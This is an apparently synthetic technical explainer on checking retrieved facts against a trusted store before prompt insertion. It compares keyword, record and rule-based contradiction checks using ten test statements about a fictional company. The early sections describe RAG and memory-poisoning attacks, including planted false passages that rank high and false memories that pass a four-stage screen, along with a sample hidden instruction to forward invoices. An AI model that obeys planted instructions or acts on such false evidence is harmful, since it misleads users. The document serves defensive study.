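# Checking Retrieved Facts Against a Trusted Store Before They Enter a Prompt: Keyword Matching and Embedding-Based Contradiction Checks

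## Why retrieved statements are checked against trusted facts

A large language model bases its answers on what it learned in training and on the text of the prompt. Many AI systems automatically add passages from a document collection or notes from earlier conversations to the prompt. The model can then answer questions its training did not cover, such as those about a company's current prices or a user's travel plans. However, false sentences in the collection can also end up in the answer.

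A retrieved statement is a factual sentence that has been fetched from documents or memory and is about to enter a prompt. One safeguard is to compare each retrieved statement with a trusted store, a collection of facts that the operator treats as true for the check. The store may support the statement, contradict it, or contain nothing about it, in which case the verdict is "silent". The store contradicts a statement only if it contains a fact about the same entity, attribute, time and scope, and the two cannot both be true.

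### From document to prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the standard design for answering questions from documents. According to *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot have RAG built in.

The operator first cuts the documents into passages and stores them. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers assigned so that texts on similar matters lie close together. "How long is the warranty?" and "The guarantee runs for two years" share hardly a word, yet a good embedding model places them near each other. When a user asks something, the system embeds the question too and ranks the stored passages by their closeness to it. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

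$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The system copies the highest-ranked passages, often five or ten, into the prompt beside the question, a step called prompt insertion. The model then writes its answer with the passages in its prompt.

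None of these steps tests whether a passage is true. Cosine similarity is higher when a passage is on the right topic, so a passage that gives the wrong warranty period can still score high.

Agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser or an e-mail client, often run a similar pipeline over a collection that they help to write. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the memory system retrieves memories and places them before the task, the agent works, and when the session ends the memory system records what happened. Some systems record it by extracting single facts, while others link notes or build a graph. A false sentence from a web page may therefore be retrieved weeks later in different words, and an agent that acts on it may store the outcome as another memory.

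### Two meanings of "prompt injection"

In security writing, prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or e-mail, such as one to forward all invoices to a certain address, and the model obeys it as though the user had asked. Engineers also use the phrase for simply putting text into a prompt. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent's memory as "injected into the system prompt" when a session starts, meaning only that software copies it there.

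Fact checking against a store concerns "prompt injection" in the plain sense of adding text to a prompt, so "prompt insertion" is a safer name that avoids confusion with the attack. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) separates retrieved text that carries instructions from retrieved text that carries false evidence. Fact checking addresses the second. A false statement contains no instructions and need not come from an attacker, since an outdated page or a typing error can produce one. The two threats can still overlap, because a memory system may rewrite a planted instruction as an innocent-looking user preference.

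### What one false passage does to an answer

Early evidence came from deliberate attacks. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from each of three question sets and had GPT-4 write five short passages for each question supporting a chosen wrong answer. They put a copy of the question in front of each passage so it would rank high in the search. With these passages mixed into millions of genuine texts, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time, and 97% on Natural Questions, a widely used set of factual questions for which the system searched Wikipedia.

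That set-up favoured the attacker because the system retrieved only five passages per question, so the false ones filled almost the whole context and competing accounts rarely appeared. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with a different model and measured a 62% success rate on Natural Questions. When they added many more correct texts to the collection, the rate dropped to 3%. Another attack, whose passages describe the correct answer as outdated, still succeeded on 20% of questions with the enlarged collection.

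In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) criticised the five-out-of-five design and instead planted one false passage per question. When the passage was written without tricks to raise its rank, the search returned it for about 61.5% of questions. Once retrieved, it misled a standard RAG system on 49.3% of the questions that the system otherwise answered correctly. An agentic version, which could search again and look for corroboration, was misled on 14.9%. Better system design evidently prevents much of the damage, but that is still a high error rate for a single false passage.

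*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models using only multiple-choice questions that they answered correctly with no context. When given only a false statement as context, the models switched to the matching wrong answer in 75.4% of cases. Adding the true statement lowered the rate to 21.0% overall, with 38.1% when the false statement came first and 3.9% when it came second. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the exact rates probably do not carry over to the strongest current systems.

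Ordinary misinformation has a similar effect. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, paired 2,648 political claims with Reddit discussions and found that every system they tested judged claims less accurately with misleading retrievals than with no retrieval. In the experiments of *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), misleading passages also made models more confident in their wrong answers, even when only part of the retrieved text was misleading.

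### Why the sentence alone does not give it away

Software generally can't identify a false statement from its text alone. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) explains why, using the example of a memory that records 15 Spotify playlists for a user who has 20. The false version has the same grammar, tone and vocabulary as the true one. A scanner could reject it only by already knowing the correct number, which would make the memory unnecessary.

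Some manufactured falsehoods can be detected without checking them against trusted facts, because the text carries traces of how it was made. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reports that a filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, caught nearly all of the false passages that the researchers had regenerated from one attack's template. The same kind of filter did not catch the original attackers' own text. It had detected a habit of one generator, and an accurate text from that generator could share that habit.

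A capable model can reject "Tim Cook runs OpenAI" without consulting a store by comparing the sentence with facts it absorbed in training. This check still relies on knowledge from outside the sentence, and that knowledge doesn't cover private facts or anything that changed after training.

Cryptographic signatures do not help here either. A valid signature shows that an authorised component wrote an entry, but the entry may still be false (*Proof-of-Execution Memory*, 2026).

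Karunanidhi also measured the problem, and readers need three standard terms to understand the results. Suppose a check examines 1,000 retrieved statements, 50 of which contradict the trusted store, and it flags 60 statements, 40 of which are actual contradictions.

- **Recall** is the share of real contradictions that the check flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged statements that really are contradictions: 40 of 60, or 67%.
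- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless statements that the check flags: 20 of 950, or about 2%.

Detectors of hidden instructions use the same measures, with instructions in place of contradictions.

The experiment used LongMemEval, a benchmark that spreads the evidence for each question across roughly 50 chat sessions. For 120 questions, a model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short chat exchanges that asserted it. The model wrote them in a single pass, and they contained no instructions to the agent and were not tuned against the search. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the collection, but accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A false memory ranked first for every question, and false memories took up a fifth of the retrieved text.

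All 360 false memories passed a four-stage screen, which checked format limits, searched for passwords and other secrets, applied rules for known attack phrases, and ran a language-model classifier. The same screen does well against hidden instructions in tool output. With the better of two classifiers, its recall was 0.832, and its false positive rate was 3.5% on harmless sentences deliberately seeded with suspicious words.

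Karunanidhi builds Aegis, the only memory system tested. The findings are unflattering to Aegis, so bias in its favour is unlikely to explain them. The attacker had an advantage because they knew the questions in advance and phrased the memories to match. But the attacker never adapted to the defences, and one who did would presumably do better.

Dash and colleagues found a less extreme version of the same gap. The best ready-made detector in their tests caught 84.4% of planted texts with explicit markers such as commands, but 42.5% of those phrased as ordinary facts, past cases or procedures. It may have caught that many of the second kind because some of them steer the agent towards something odd in itself, such as typing a password into an unfamiliar website, whereas a wrong playlist count does not look odd.

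Aegis has a second defence, which ranks memories partly by the channel they came through. At its default setting, accuracy under attack was 0.317, statistically no better than without the defence. Giving the channel more weight raised accuracy to 0.475. But in another test, with no attack and with the true evidence arriving through an untrusted channel, the heavier weight cut accuracy from 0.858 to 0.042. The channel label records where a memory came from, and true statements often come from untrusted sources.

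With a trusted store, software can check whether a retrieved sentence conflicts with one that somebody has already vouched for, instead of judging it alone. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI), the classification of a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, the stored fact "The warranty lasts 24 months" entails "The warranty lasts more than a year", contradicts "The warranty lasts 12 months", and is neutral towards "The warranty covers the battery". The check can flag the planted memory as a contradiction if the store holds the true playlist count. Otherwise it can't settle whether the memory is true, and the operator has only the memory itself to judge, as the screen did.

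### Checking at entry and checking at retrieval

A system can compare a text with the trusted store when the text is added to the collection, or later, after a search returns it and before it enters a prompt.

A check at entry can permanently keep out a false sentence before a memory system summarises it, merges it with other notes or copies it elsewhere. It runs once per text and can take into account the surrounding passage and the speaker. A check at retrieval runs each time the text comes up, often on a short extract. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, compared the two positions on harmless conversations, using the same language model as judge and no store of facts. The entry check blocked 0.4% of conversation turns and added 1.5% to the system's token use (tokens are the word fragments providers use to measure model usage). The retrieval check dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged,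 removed at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and added 3.0% to token use. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found good reason to drop only two. Neither check measurably lowered the accuracy of answers. The checks also used different prompts, so position alone may not explain the differences in their results.

Statements are checked at retrieval because checking them before they are stored can let unsupported or harmful ones through. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a model compared proposed memories with the conversation meant to support them and still admitted 77% to 85% of the unsupported ones, depending on the method. Yang and colleagues also cite work on records that pass a filter at storage and cause harm only later, when combined with other records.

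A stored statement can be true when it is saved and become outdated later. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old policy and the policy that replaced it. Two of the systems returned both policies, one of them only under a non-default setting. Both systems ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario, and agents took the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials. Checking the old policy when it was stored could not have prevented this, because it was correct then. Shen and colleagues built a guard that, at retrieval, withholds an outdated fact if the memory system exposes a label marking it as revoked or if the returned facts give incompatible values. If the label is missing and the search does not return the newer fact, the guard has nothing to compare the old fact with. An up-to-date trusted store could supply the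 newer fact.

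## When two statements contradict each other

Suppose a trusted store holds two facts about a fictional company:

- "Maria Ostrov has been chief executive of Delmar Foods since 2021."
- "The Delmar plant's pressure limit is 15 bar."

A search then returns the sentence "Peter Lund is chief executive of Delmar Foods". Most readers would see a contradiction, but "Peter Lund is an employee of Delmar Foods" has the same grammar and contradicts nothing. The grammar doesn't show that a company normally has one chief executive and many employees, so a check needs another source for that knowledge.

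In strict logic, two sentences contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) preferred a looser standard in *Finding Contradictions in Text* for software that reads ordinary text, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. They count "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" as a contradiction, although each could have sold the other a boat. By the same standard, the sentence about Lund contradicts the store, even though a few companies have two chief executives.

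### Entity, attribute, time and scope

A factual statement gives an entity *e* a value *v* for some attribute *a*. It holds for a period *T* and within a scope *s*, meaning the circumstances it covers. A retrieved statement *r* contradicts a stored fact *f* if all of these conditions hold:

$$e_r=e_f,\quad a_r=a_f,\quad T_r\cap T_f\neq\varnothing,\quad s_r\cap s_f\neq\varnothing,\quad v_r\perp v_f$$

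The third and fourth conditions require the periods and the scopes to overlap, and the last requires the values to be mutually exclusive. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) included nearly the same list in the instructions for a language-model judge, but without a separate condition for scope.

If the entities differ, different values don't contradict each other. De Marneffe et al. give the example of one text that puts the diameter of Pluto's moon at about 25 miles and another that puts the diameter of Titan at 5,100 km. Software that takes "moon" to mean the same object in both will wrongly report a conflict. If the attributes differ, the retrieved statement is irrelevant to the stored fact or only adds detail. For example, "The plant ran at 12 bar on Tuesday" gives an operating pressure, while the store holds only the pressure limit.

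In *TOKI*, Wang (2026) distinguishes the period when a fact is true in the world from the period when a database lists it as current. Only the first matters for contradiction. Wang's periods include their first instant and exclude their last, so a chief executive whose term ends on 1 January does not overlap with a successor who starts that day. Real texts are seldom this exact. When the evidence gives only dates, the system in *Time and Space* (2026) reports a "potential" conflict and leaves the decision to the user, since someone can be in one city in the morning and travel to another in the evening.

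Two statements that seem to contradict each other may differ in scope. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who drinks coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. Similarly, a limit of 20 bar during a water-pressure test need not conflict with a limit of 15 bar in normal operation.

Tao and colleagues also distinguish later statements that update a fact from later statements that are false, though the two can look alike. When a user moves house, the old address becomes outdated, but a later remark giving a different birthplace is false because birthplaces don't change. A sentence naming a new chief executive could be an error or a legitimate update. If both statements carry dates and the periods don't overlap, they don't contradict each other. If the store still lists the old value as current, they do. The comparison can detect this conflict but can't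 establish which one is right, and it may be the retrieved statement.

Most disagreement between sources is of a milder kind. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduced a set of 458 search queries, chosen because their results were likely to disagree, and had experts label each one. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| What the experts found | Queries |
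|---|---|
| No conflict, apart from wording or level of detail | 161 |
| Complementary answers that can all be correct | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | 115 |
| Outdated information | 62 |
| Misinformation | 5 |

Only the last two rows, about 15% of the queries, involve a source that gives a wrong or outdated answer to a factual question. A checker that flagged every difference would mostly flag harmless ones.

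### Attributes with one value and with many

A person has only one birthplace but can speak several languages, so "Ostrov speaks Danish" and "Ostrov speaks Russian" are compatible unless one of the sentences includes the word "only". Logicians call a relation functional if it has only one value per entity, as birthplace does.

Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, tried to learn from text which relations are functional, meaning that each subject has only one value. Their program extracted claims from 117 million web pages and looked at how the values were spread. For Mozart's birthplace, 66 of 70 extractions gave Salzburg, whereas "lived in" was divided among Vienna, Prague and Salzburg. Of the 20 relations the program rated most likely to be functional, 15 were. The researchers labelled 8,844 pairs of claims from these 20 relations that gave different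 values for the same name, and found that only 110 (1.2%) were genuine contradictions.

The other pairs were compatible, for several reasons. Mozart was born in both Salzburg and Austria, because Salzburg is in Austria. "Renal failure" and "kidney failure" are synonyms. "Born in" can introduce a year or a town, and two men named John Smith can have different birth years. The researchers traced 49% of their program's false alarms to ambiguous names and 34% to missing knowledge about which places contain which. The 1.2% reflects noisy web text and the extraction software of 2008, so a curated store should do much better, but the same kinds of false alarm will still occur.

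An operator can avoid guessing whether two values conflict by declaring which attributes take only one value. The memory server in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) runs its structural contradiction detector only on attributes it treats as single-valued. Without such a rule, Wang's definition of a contradiction is too broad. It counts two facts as contradictory if they share a subject and attribute, differ in value and overlap in time. Wang's example is a patient recorded as taking penicillin and then amoxicillin. A patient can take two medicines at once, so the records conflict only if the prescription allows just one.

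Numbers need further rules for units and rounding. The pressure limit of 15 bar equals 1,500 kPa, and 218 psi is the same limit, rounded. De Marneffe and her co-authors represent numbers as ranges, so that "over 100" is compatible with 200. A check can likewise treat rounded values as ranges, convert both to one unit, and flag them only if the ranges do not overlap.

Deciding how much tolerance to allow is harder. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, classified the inconsistencies they found between Wikipedia facts. Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7%, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a year. A generous tolerance would therefore hide nearly a quarter of all the inconsistencies. It makes sense to allow rounding for measurements but not for years or counts, unless the text signals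 an approximation with a word such as "about".

### Why there are three verdicts

The store holds nothing about Delmar's finance chief, so a check that can only answer "confirmed" or "contradicted" will misclassify the statement "Lund is Delmar's finance chief". Semnani and colleagues use three labels, "Supports", "Refutes" and "Not Enough Information", which correspond to supported, contradicted and silent.

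A system can insert a retrieved statement that the trusted store supports and hold back one that the store contradicts. If the store does neither, the system's designers have to choose whether to insert the statement. A store of two facts covers almost nothing, so a system that dropped every statement outside it would use very little of its document collection.

One conflicting fact is enough to establish a contradiction, but a "silent" verdict is certain only after a search of the whole store. Semnani and colleagues had this difficulty with Wikipedia. Their annotators reviewed an average of 21 passages before labelling a fact consistent, and the researchers still describe that label as strong verification, not proof. A program can compare every fact in a small store, but in a large one a "silent" verdict may only mean that the search missed the relevant entry.

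### The ten test statements

The following ten statements cover the conditions above and are the test cases for every check in the later sections. Some depend on surrounding text, which is assumed to identify "Lund" as Peter Lund, "the firm" as Delmar Foods and "the limit" as the plant's pressure limit. DLMR is the company's stock ticker, and "run", "boss" and "led" refer to the chief executive's job. The operator has declared that Delmar has one chief executive at a time and treats both stored facts as current.

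| Retrieved statement | Right verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Delmar Foods is run by Maria Ostrov | Supported | Same value in other words |
| (b) Peter Lund is chief executive of Delmar Foods | Contradicted | Value: only one person can hold the post |
| (c) DLMR's boss is Peter Lund | Contradicted | Entity: DLMR is Delmar Foods, so this repeats (b) |
| (d) Maria Ostrov is not chief executive of Delmar Foods | Contradicted | Value: direct negation of the stored fact |
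| (e) Lund was chief executive in 2019 | Silent | Time: the stored fact starts in 2021 |
| (f) Lund is Delmar's finance chief | Silent | Attribute: a different post |
| (g) Since Ostrov left, Lund has led the firm | Contradicted | Time: the stored fact has Ostrov still in office |
| (h) The report that Lund is chief executive is false | Supported | Value: if Ostrov holds the post, Lund does not |
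| (i) The limit is 1,500 kPa | Supported | Value: equal to 15 bar after conversion |
| (j) The limit is 25 bar | Contradicted | Value: 25 bar is not 15 bar |

Five of the ten are contradictions, so a check that flagged everything would reach a recall of 100% with a precision of only 50%.

Statement (g) is the most likely to be a legitimate update. "Contradicted" is still the right verdict, because the check compares the statement with the current store. The operator can then find out whether Ostrov has left.

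Statement (h) correctly denies a false claim. The store supports the denial, although it doesn't record whether such a report exists. Reported claims without a denial are less clear. "A newspaper reported that Lund is chief executive" could be true even if Ostrov holds the post. De Marneffe and her co-authors would still mark it as a contradiction, because they count conflicts between reported claims. Doing the same before prompt insertion seems sensible, because a model could easily repeat the claim without the attribution.

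### Separate detectors for separate conflicts

Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, turned conditions like these into a series of detectors. Their program scores chatbots on long conversations, so it compares new claims with the conversation's earlier claims instead of a trusted store. A language model first extracts each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, for example (Delmar Foods, has chief executive, Maria Ostrov). It also labels the claim "exclusive" if only one value is possible or "additive" if several can coexist. Fixed rules then compare new and old claims that involve the same entity, using the cosine similarity of the two relations and of the two objects. The program applies the rules in this order and stops at the first that fires:

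1. **Negation.** Exactly one of the relations contains a word such as "not" or "never", and the objects have a similarity above 0.40.
2. **Opposites.** The relations appear as a pair in a hand-made list, such as "increases" and "decreases".
3. **Guards.** The program drops pairs that it should not compare, such as a statement of fact and a piece of advice.
4. **Numbers.** The relations have a similarity above 0.70 and the numerals differ.
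5. **Exclusive values.** Both claims are exclusive, the relations have a similarity above 0.85 and the objects one below 0.35. For two objects of the same type, such as two people, the ceiling rises to 0.85.
6. **Drift.** A fallback rule penalises remaining pairs whose relations are similar but whose objects differ in meaning.

Before the comparison, a revision filter looks for words such as "change", "replace" or "instead" in the user's message. If a user asks to change a slogan, the filter removes the old slogan from the comparison, so the new one is not flagged as a contradiction.

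Shil and Samui measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on six purpose-built conversations. The full program scored 89% on negation, 77% on opposites and 71% on numbers. Removing the negation rule cut the negation score to 41%, and removing the number rule cut the number score to 49%, while scores on the other types fell by at most five points. This suggests that the rules catch different contradictions, though six conversations are too few to predict performance elsewhere.

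The number rule would catch (j) in the Delmar statements. It would also flag (i), because it compares bare numerals and 1,500 is not 15. The exclusive-value rule can catch (b) if the extracted claim has Delmar Foods as its subject and Lund as its object. If the extraction makes Lund the subject, both claims have "Delmar Foods" as their object, and the rule detects no difference. Shil and Samui report that faulty extraction was the main source of errors.

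Two parts of the design are poorly suited to a trusted store. The drift rule is meant to penalise "I wash dirty dishes" followed by "I sweep the kitchen floor", although both can be true of one person. The revision filter works because users have the authority to change their own slogans, but a retrieved document has no authority to change the store. If the filter accepted revision words from documents, "Lund replaced Ostrov" would bypass the check.

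### Contradictions that need a reasoning step

Some contradictions appear only after an inference. Ritter and colleagues describe the general case with a body of background knowledge *K*:

$$K\wedge T\models\neg H$$

Here *T* and *H* are the two statements, and the formula means that *K* and *T* together imply that *H* is false, although *T* alone does not. Even statement (b) conflicts with the store only when combined with the rule that Delmar has one chief executive. An operator can write a rule like that in advance, but many inferences are harder to foresee. De Marneffe and her co-authors pair a report that police defused some rockets while 100 people were working in the plant with a sentence stating that 100 people were injured. To see the contradiction, the reader has to know that defused rockets don't explode.

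*STALE* (2026) uses a model to write such cases. The model is given an old statement about a user and must write a new one that implies a different value for the same attribute, without naming the attribute or using a negation. If the old statement is that the user lives in Lisbon, the new one might mention the neighbours at the user's flat in Oslo.

*WikiContradict*, by Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), collects naturally occurring contradictions from Wikipedia, where editors tag inconsistent passages. In February 2024 the researchers gathered about 1,200 articles with such tags. They checked 261 tags, using the edit history and discussion pages where necessary, and confirmed 130. For each confirmed tag, an annotator extracted the two conflicting passages, edited them so that each made sense alone, explained the conflict and wrote at least one question that the passages answer differently.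 Each tag took about 30 minutes on average, and the work produced 253 question-and-passage sets.

The annotators labelled 161 of these conflicts (64%) explicit. In one, two passages disagree on whether two or three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse. The other 92 (36%) were implicit. In one of these, a passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives only the 1,959 people aboard and the 1,195 who died, so the reader has to subtract to get 764. In another, one passage calls a group of animals monotypic and the other mentions differences from "species to species", so only a reader who knows what "monotypic" means would notice the conflict. Zahweh and colleagues' judges missed more implicit conflicts than explicit ones.

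An older collection of 131 contradictions, which De Marneffe and her co-authors gathered from news, Wikipedia and other sources, has a similar mix. About 56% involved numbers, negation or opposites, which they considered relatively easy to detect. The rest depended on subtler wording, sentence structure or knowledge of the world.

Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors had resolved many of the tagged conflicts since Hou and colleagues collected the tags. The paired passages still contradict each other, but a program that looks up the current articles may no longer find the conflict. Semnani and colleagues therefore used a frozen copy of Wikipedia from November 2024 for their own benchmark.

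## Keyword and record matching

The simplest check is keyword matching. For each trusted fact, the operator lists the words that name the entity, the words that name the attribute, and the trusted value. Software then flags any text that contains the entity and the attribute but lacks the value. At Delmar Foods, it would flag a text that contains "Delmar Foods" and "chief executive" but not "Ostrov", or one that contains "Delmar plant" and "limit" but not "15 bar".

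This check flags only (b), "Peter Lund is chief executive of Delmar Foods", when applied to the ten test statements exactly as written. Seven of the ten don't contain the company's full name. A more practical version takes the entity from the document's title or the preceding sentences, so the statement needs to contain only the attribute. That version flags (b), (e), (h), (i) and (j). Only (b) and (j) are contradictions, out of five in the test set, so recall and precision are both 40%. Flagging all ten statements would have given 50% precision.

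The false alarms have different causes. Statement (e) is about 2019, and the check ignores dates. Statement (i) gives the right limit as 1,500 kPa, which doesn't match the string "15 bar". Statement (h), "The report that Lund is chief executive is false", agrees with the store, but the check flags it because it repeats the claim it denies, as denials normally do. A list of forbidden phrases would also flag (h), since an operator would forbid "Lund is chief executive".

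Statement (d), "Maria Ostrov is not chief executive of Delmar Foods", passes the check because it contains the trusted name. Some keyword checks therefore look for negation. One example is spool-memory, an open-source memory for AI coding tools. According to its source code (*spool-memory 0.2.3*, docs.rs), it first compares the words of a new text with those of each stored memory of the same type. It divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two texts (the Jaccard similarity) and continues only if the result is at least 0.3. It then flags the new text if it contains a marker such as "not", "never", "no longer" or "instead of".

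When every word is counted, statement (d) has a similarity of 7/13, or 0.54, to the stored fact about Ostrov. The check flags it because it contains "not". Statement (b) scores 5/14, or 0.36, but it passes because it only swaps one name for another and contains no marker. According to a comment in the code, missing a contradiction is better than raising a false alarm. The program can still raise false alarms because it also finds markers inside longer words. For example, it would treat "Maria Ostrov is a notable chief executive of Delmar Foods" as a negation because "notable" begins with "not".

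### Comparing values instead of words

A record check extracts an entity *e*, an attribute *a*, a value *v* and a unit *u* from the text. It looks up the stored record for that entity and attribute, then compares the values. If *v*ₛ is the stored value, *c* converts the extracted value to the stored unit, and *ε* is the largest difference the operator allows, the verdict is:

$$
\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}
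\text{silent} & \text{if the store has no record for }(e,a)\\
\text{supported} & \text{if } |c(v)-v_s|\le\varepsilon\\
\text{contradicted} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

For names, the program tests whether the two strings are equal after removing differences in capitals and spacing.

The key is the combination of fields used for the lookup, and it determines which conflicts the check can find. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the state of software projects with a key made of entity, attribute, code branch and environment. The test version of a program can then use a different database from the live version without causing a conflict. A similar field at Delmar could separate the limit for normal operation from the limit during a water-pressure test.

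*mempal 0.6.1* (docs.rs), another open-source memory for coding agents, has a fact checker that matches on a pair of entities instead. The checker uses a hand-written table to find relations that can't both hold between the same two people, such as "husband of" and "brother of". It also flags expired facts and names within two letters of a known one. None of these rules would catch (b), because Lund and Delmar are a different pair from Ostrov and Delmar.

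Each attribute also needs its own comparison rule. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) uses a registry that specifies whether an attribute takes one value or several, how to normalise a value, and when two values count as equal.

For numbers, Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, defines four rules that an operator can switch on separately. The system checks figures in a model's answers before a user sees them, but the same rules suit retrieved statements:

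- Exact: the two values are equal.
- Rounded: the two values are equal after rounding to a set number of decimals.
- Alias: the values are equal after applying an approved scale word, such as "K" for thousands.
- Tolerance: the values differ by no more than a set margin, and the text contains a word such as "about".

The rounding rule can match figures that differ because it rounds both numbers. In Solatorio's example, growth in the Philippines is 5.7%. A rule that rounds to whole numbers would match this with 6%, but also with 6.4%, which is not a rounded form of 5.7%. A safer rule would round only the stored value, to the precision used in the text.

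For the test set, suppose the extractor takes the entity from context, handles dates and converts units. It recognises the words "chief executive" and "limit" but not their synonyms, and it ignores negation.

| Retrieved statement | Right verdict | Keyword check | Record check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Delmar Foods is run by Maria Ostrov | Supported | Passed | Silent (error) |
| (b) Peter Lund is chief executive of Delmar Foods | Contradicted | Flagged | Contradicted |
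| (c) DLMR's boss is Peter Lund | Contradicted | Passed (error) | Silent (error) |
| (d) Maria Ostrov is not chief executive of Delmar Foods | Contradicted | Passed (error) | Supported (error) |
| (e) Lund was chief executive in 2019 | Silent | Flagged (error) | Silent |
| (f) Lund is Delmar's finance chief | Silent | Passed | Silent |
| (g) Since Ostrov left, Lund has led the firm | Contradicted | Passed (error) | Silent (error) |
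| (h) The report that Lund is chief executive is false | Supported | Flagged (error) | Contradicted (error) |
| (i) The limit is 1,500 kPa | Supported | Flagged (error) | Supported |
| (j) The limit is 25 bar | Contradicted | Flagged | Contradicted |

The record check avoids the false alarms on the date and the unit, which raises precision to 67% but leaves recall at 40%. The error on (d) is worse than a miss because the check marks a false statement as confirmed.

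Adding a field for negation would correct both (d) and (h), giving a recall of 60% with no false alarms on this small set. The extractor would then have to work out what each negation applies to. In "Lund, who is not Danish, is chief executive of Delmar Foods", the "not" applies to Lund's nationality rather than the job.

### How RAGShield extracts and compares amounts

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, built a record check for tax and benefit information, where one wrong amount can cost a citizen money. Readers should use the second version of the paper, because the first describes a different system. The program works in five steps:

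1. Patterns for dollar amounts, percentages, monthly rates and dates find the values in a text.
2. The program tests each sentence against 120 patterns for tax and benefit terms. It tries specific terms, such as "401(k) contribution limit", before general ones, such as "catch-up contribution". Another 16 patterns find qualifiers, such as "single filer".
3. A sentence without a recognised term takes one from its neighbours. The program carries terms forward from earlier sentences, then fills any gaps at the start of the passage from later ones.
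4. The program looks up the entity, attribute and unit in a registry of claims. If it finds nothing, it drops the attribute and searches again. As a last resort, it looks for recorded values within 15% of the claimed one.
5. The program sets aside records from the claim's own source and calculates how many of the remaining records agree with the claim.

For a claimed value *v* and a set *M* of remaining records with values *v*ₘ, the agreement is:

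$$
\kappa=\frac{|\{m\in M: |v_m-v|\le\varepsilon\}|}{|M|}
$$

If at least two records remain, the program labels the claim "verified" if *κ* is above 0.8, "suspicious" if it is zero, and "disputed" otherwise. If fewer than two remain, it labels the claim "suspicious" if it differs from the available record and "unverified" otherwise. In Patil's example, a document gives the standard deduction for single filers as $15,500, but three other sources give $15,000, so *κ* is zero. The program blocks the passage and substitutes one with the agreed amount.

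A separate component has a calendar of official updates and flags amounts that change at unexpected times. US tax amounts, for instance, normally change on 1 January.

Sentences often depend on nearby text for their meaning. A tax worksheet may contain the line "Enter $12,000 if married filing jointly" and name the deduction only in its heading. But matching a value to the nearest term can pick the wrong one. If the program had suitable patterns for pressures, it would extract two different limits from "The Delmar plant's pressure limit is 15 bar. On Tuesday it ran at 12 bar."

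The broader lookups carry a similar risk. If the registry has no record of the deduction for heads of household, a search without the attribute can return the $15,000 deduction for single filers. The program would then flag a correct $22,500 because the two amounts differ.

RAGShield's registry also differs from a trusted store. In the main experiment, Patil filled it with claims from the same documents the program was checking, so the program relied on agreement between passages rather than on a trusted source. An operator with a trusted store can instead compare each claim with one approved record.

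### What the detection results leave open

Patil tested the program on 2,742 passages from five publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. It extracted 2,205 claims from 674 of them. As Patil extended the program, the share of claims with an entity attached rose from 40.5% to 99.8%:

| Version of the extractor | Patterns | Claims with an entity |
|---|---|---|
| Basic patterns | 45 | 40.5% |
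| More tax and benefit terms | 75 | 85.4% |
| Worksheet and railroad-retirement terms | 100 | 87.1% |
| Context passed between sentences | 100 | 98.5% |
| Final catch-all patterns | 120 | 99.8% |

In Patil's figures, the first 30 extra patterns added 44.9 percentage points, while context passing, which Patil calls the largest single improvement, added 11.4. For an operator in a new field, most of the work will probably be writing patterns.

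The 99.8% is the share of claims with any entity attached, correct or not, so a rule that copies a term from a neighbouring sentence will raise it even when the term is wrong. Patil measured correctness on a much smaller set of 12 passages with 25 labelled claims. The program found all 25 and made five extra extractions, for a precision of 83.3%.

In the main test, Patil altered the amounts for 86 keys in the tax passages. He changed each amount in five separate ways, raising it by $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or cutting it by about 3% to imitate the previous year's amount. The program detected all 430 changes, while a baseline that used only embeddings missed about 82% of them.

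The program had already found these 86 keys in two or more source passages, which guaranteed that it could extract the original claim and had another record to compare with the altered one. For the other 113 of the registry's 199 keys, an exact lookup would have found no second source, so the result doesn't show how often the program would catch a change to a randomly chosen amount.

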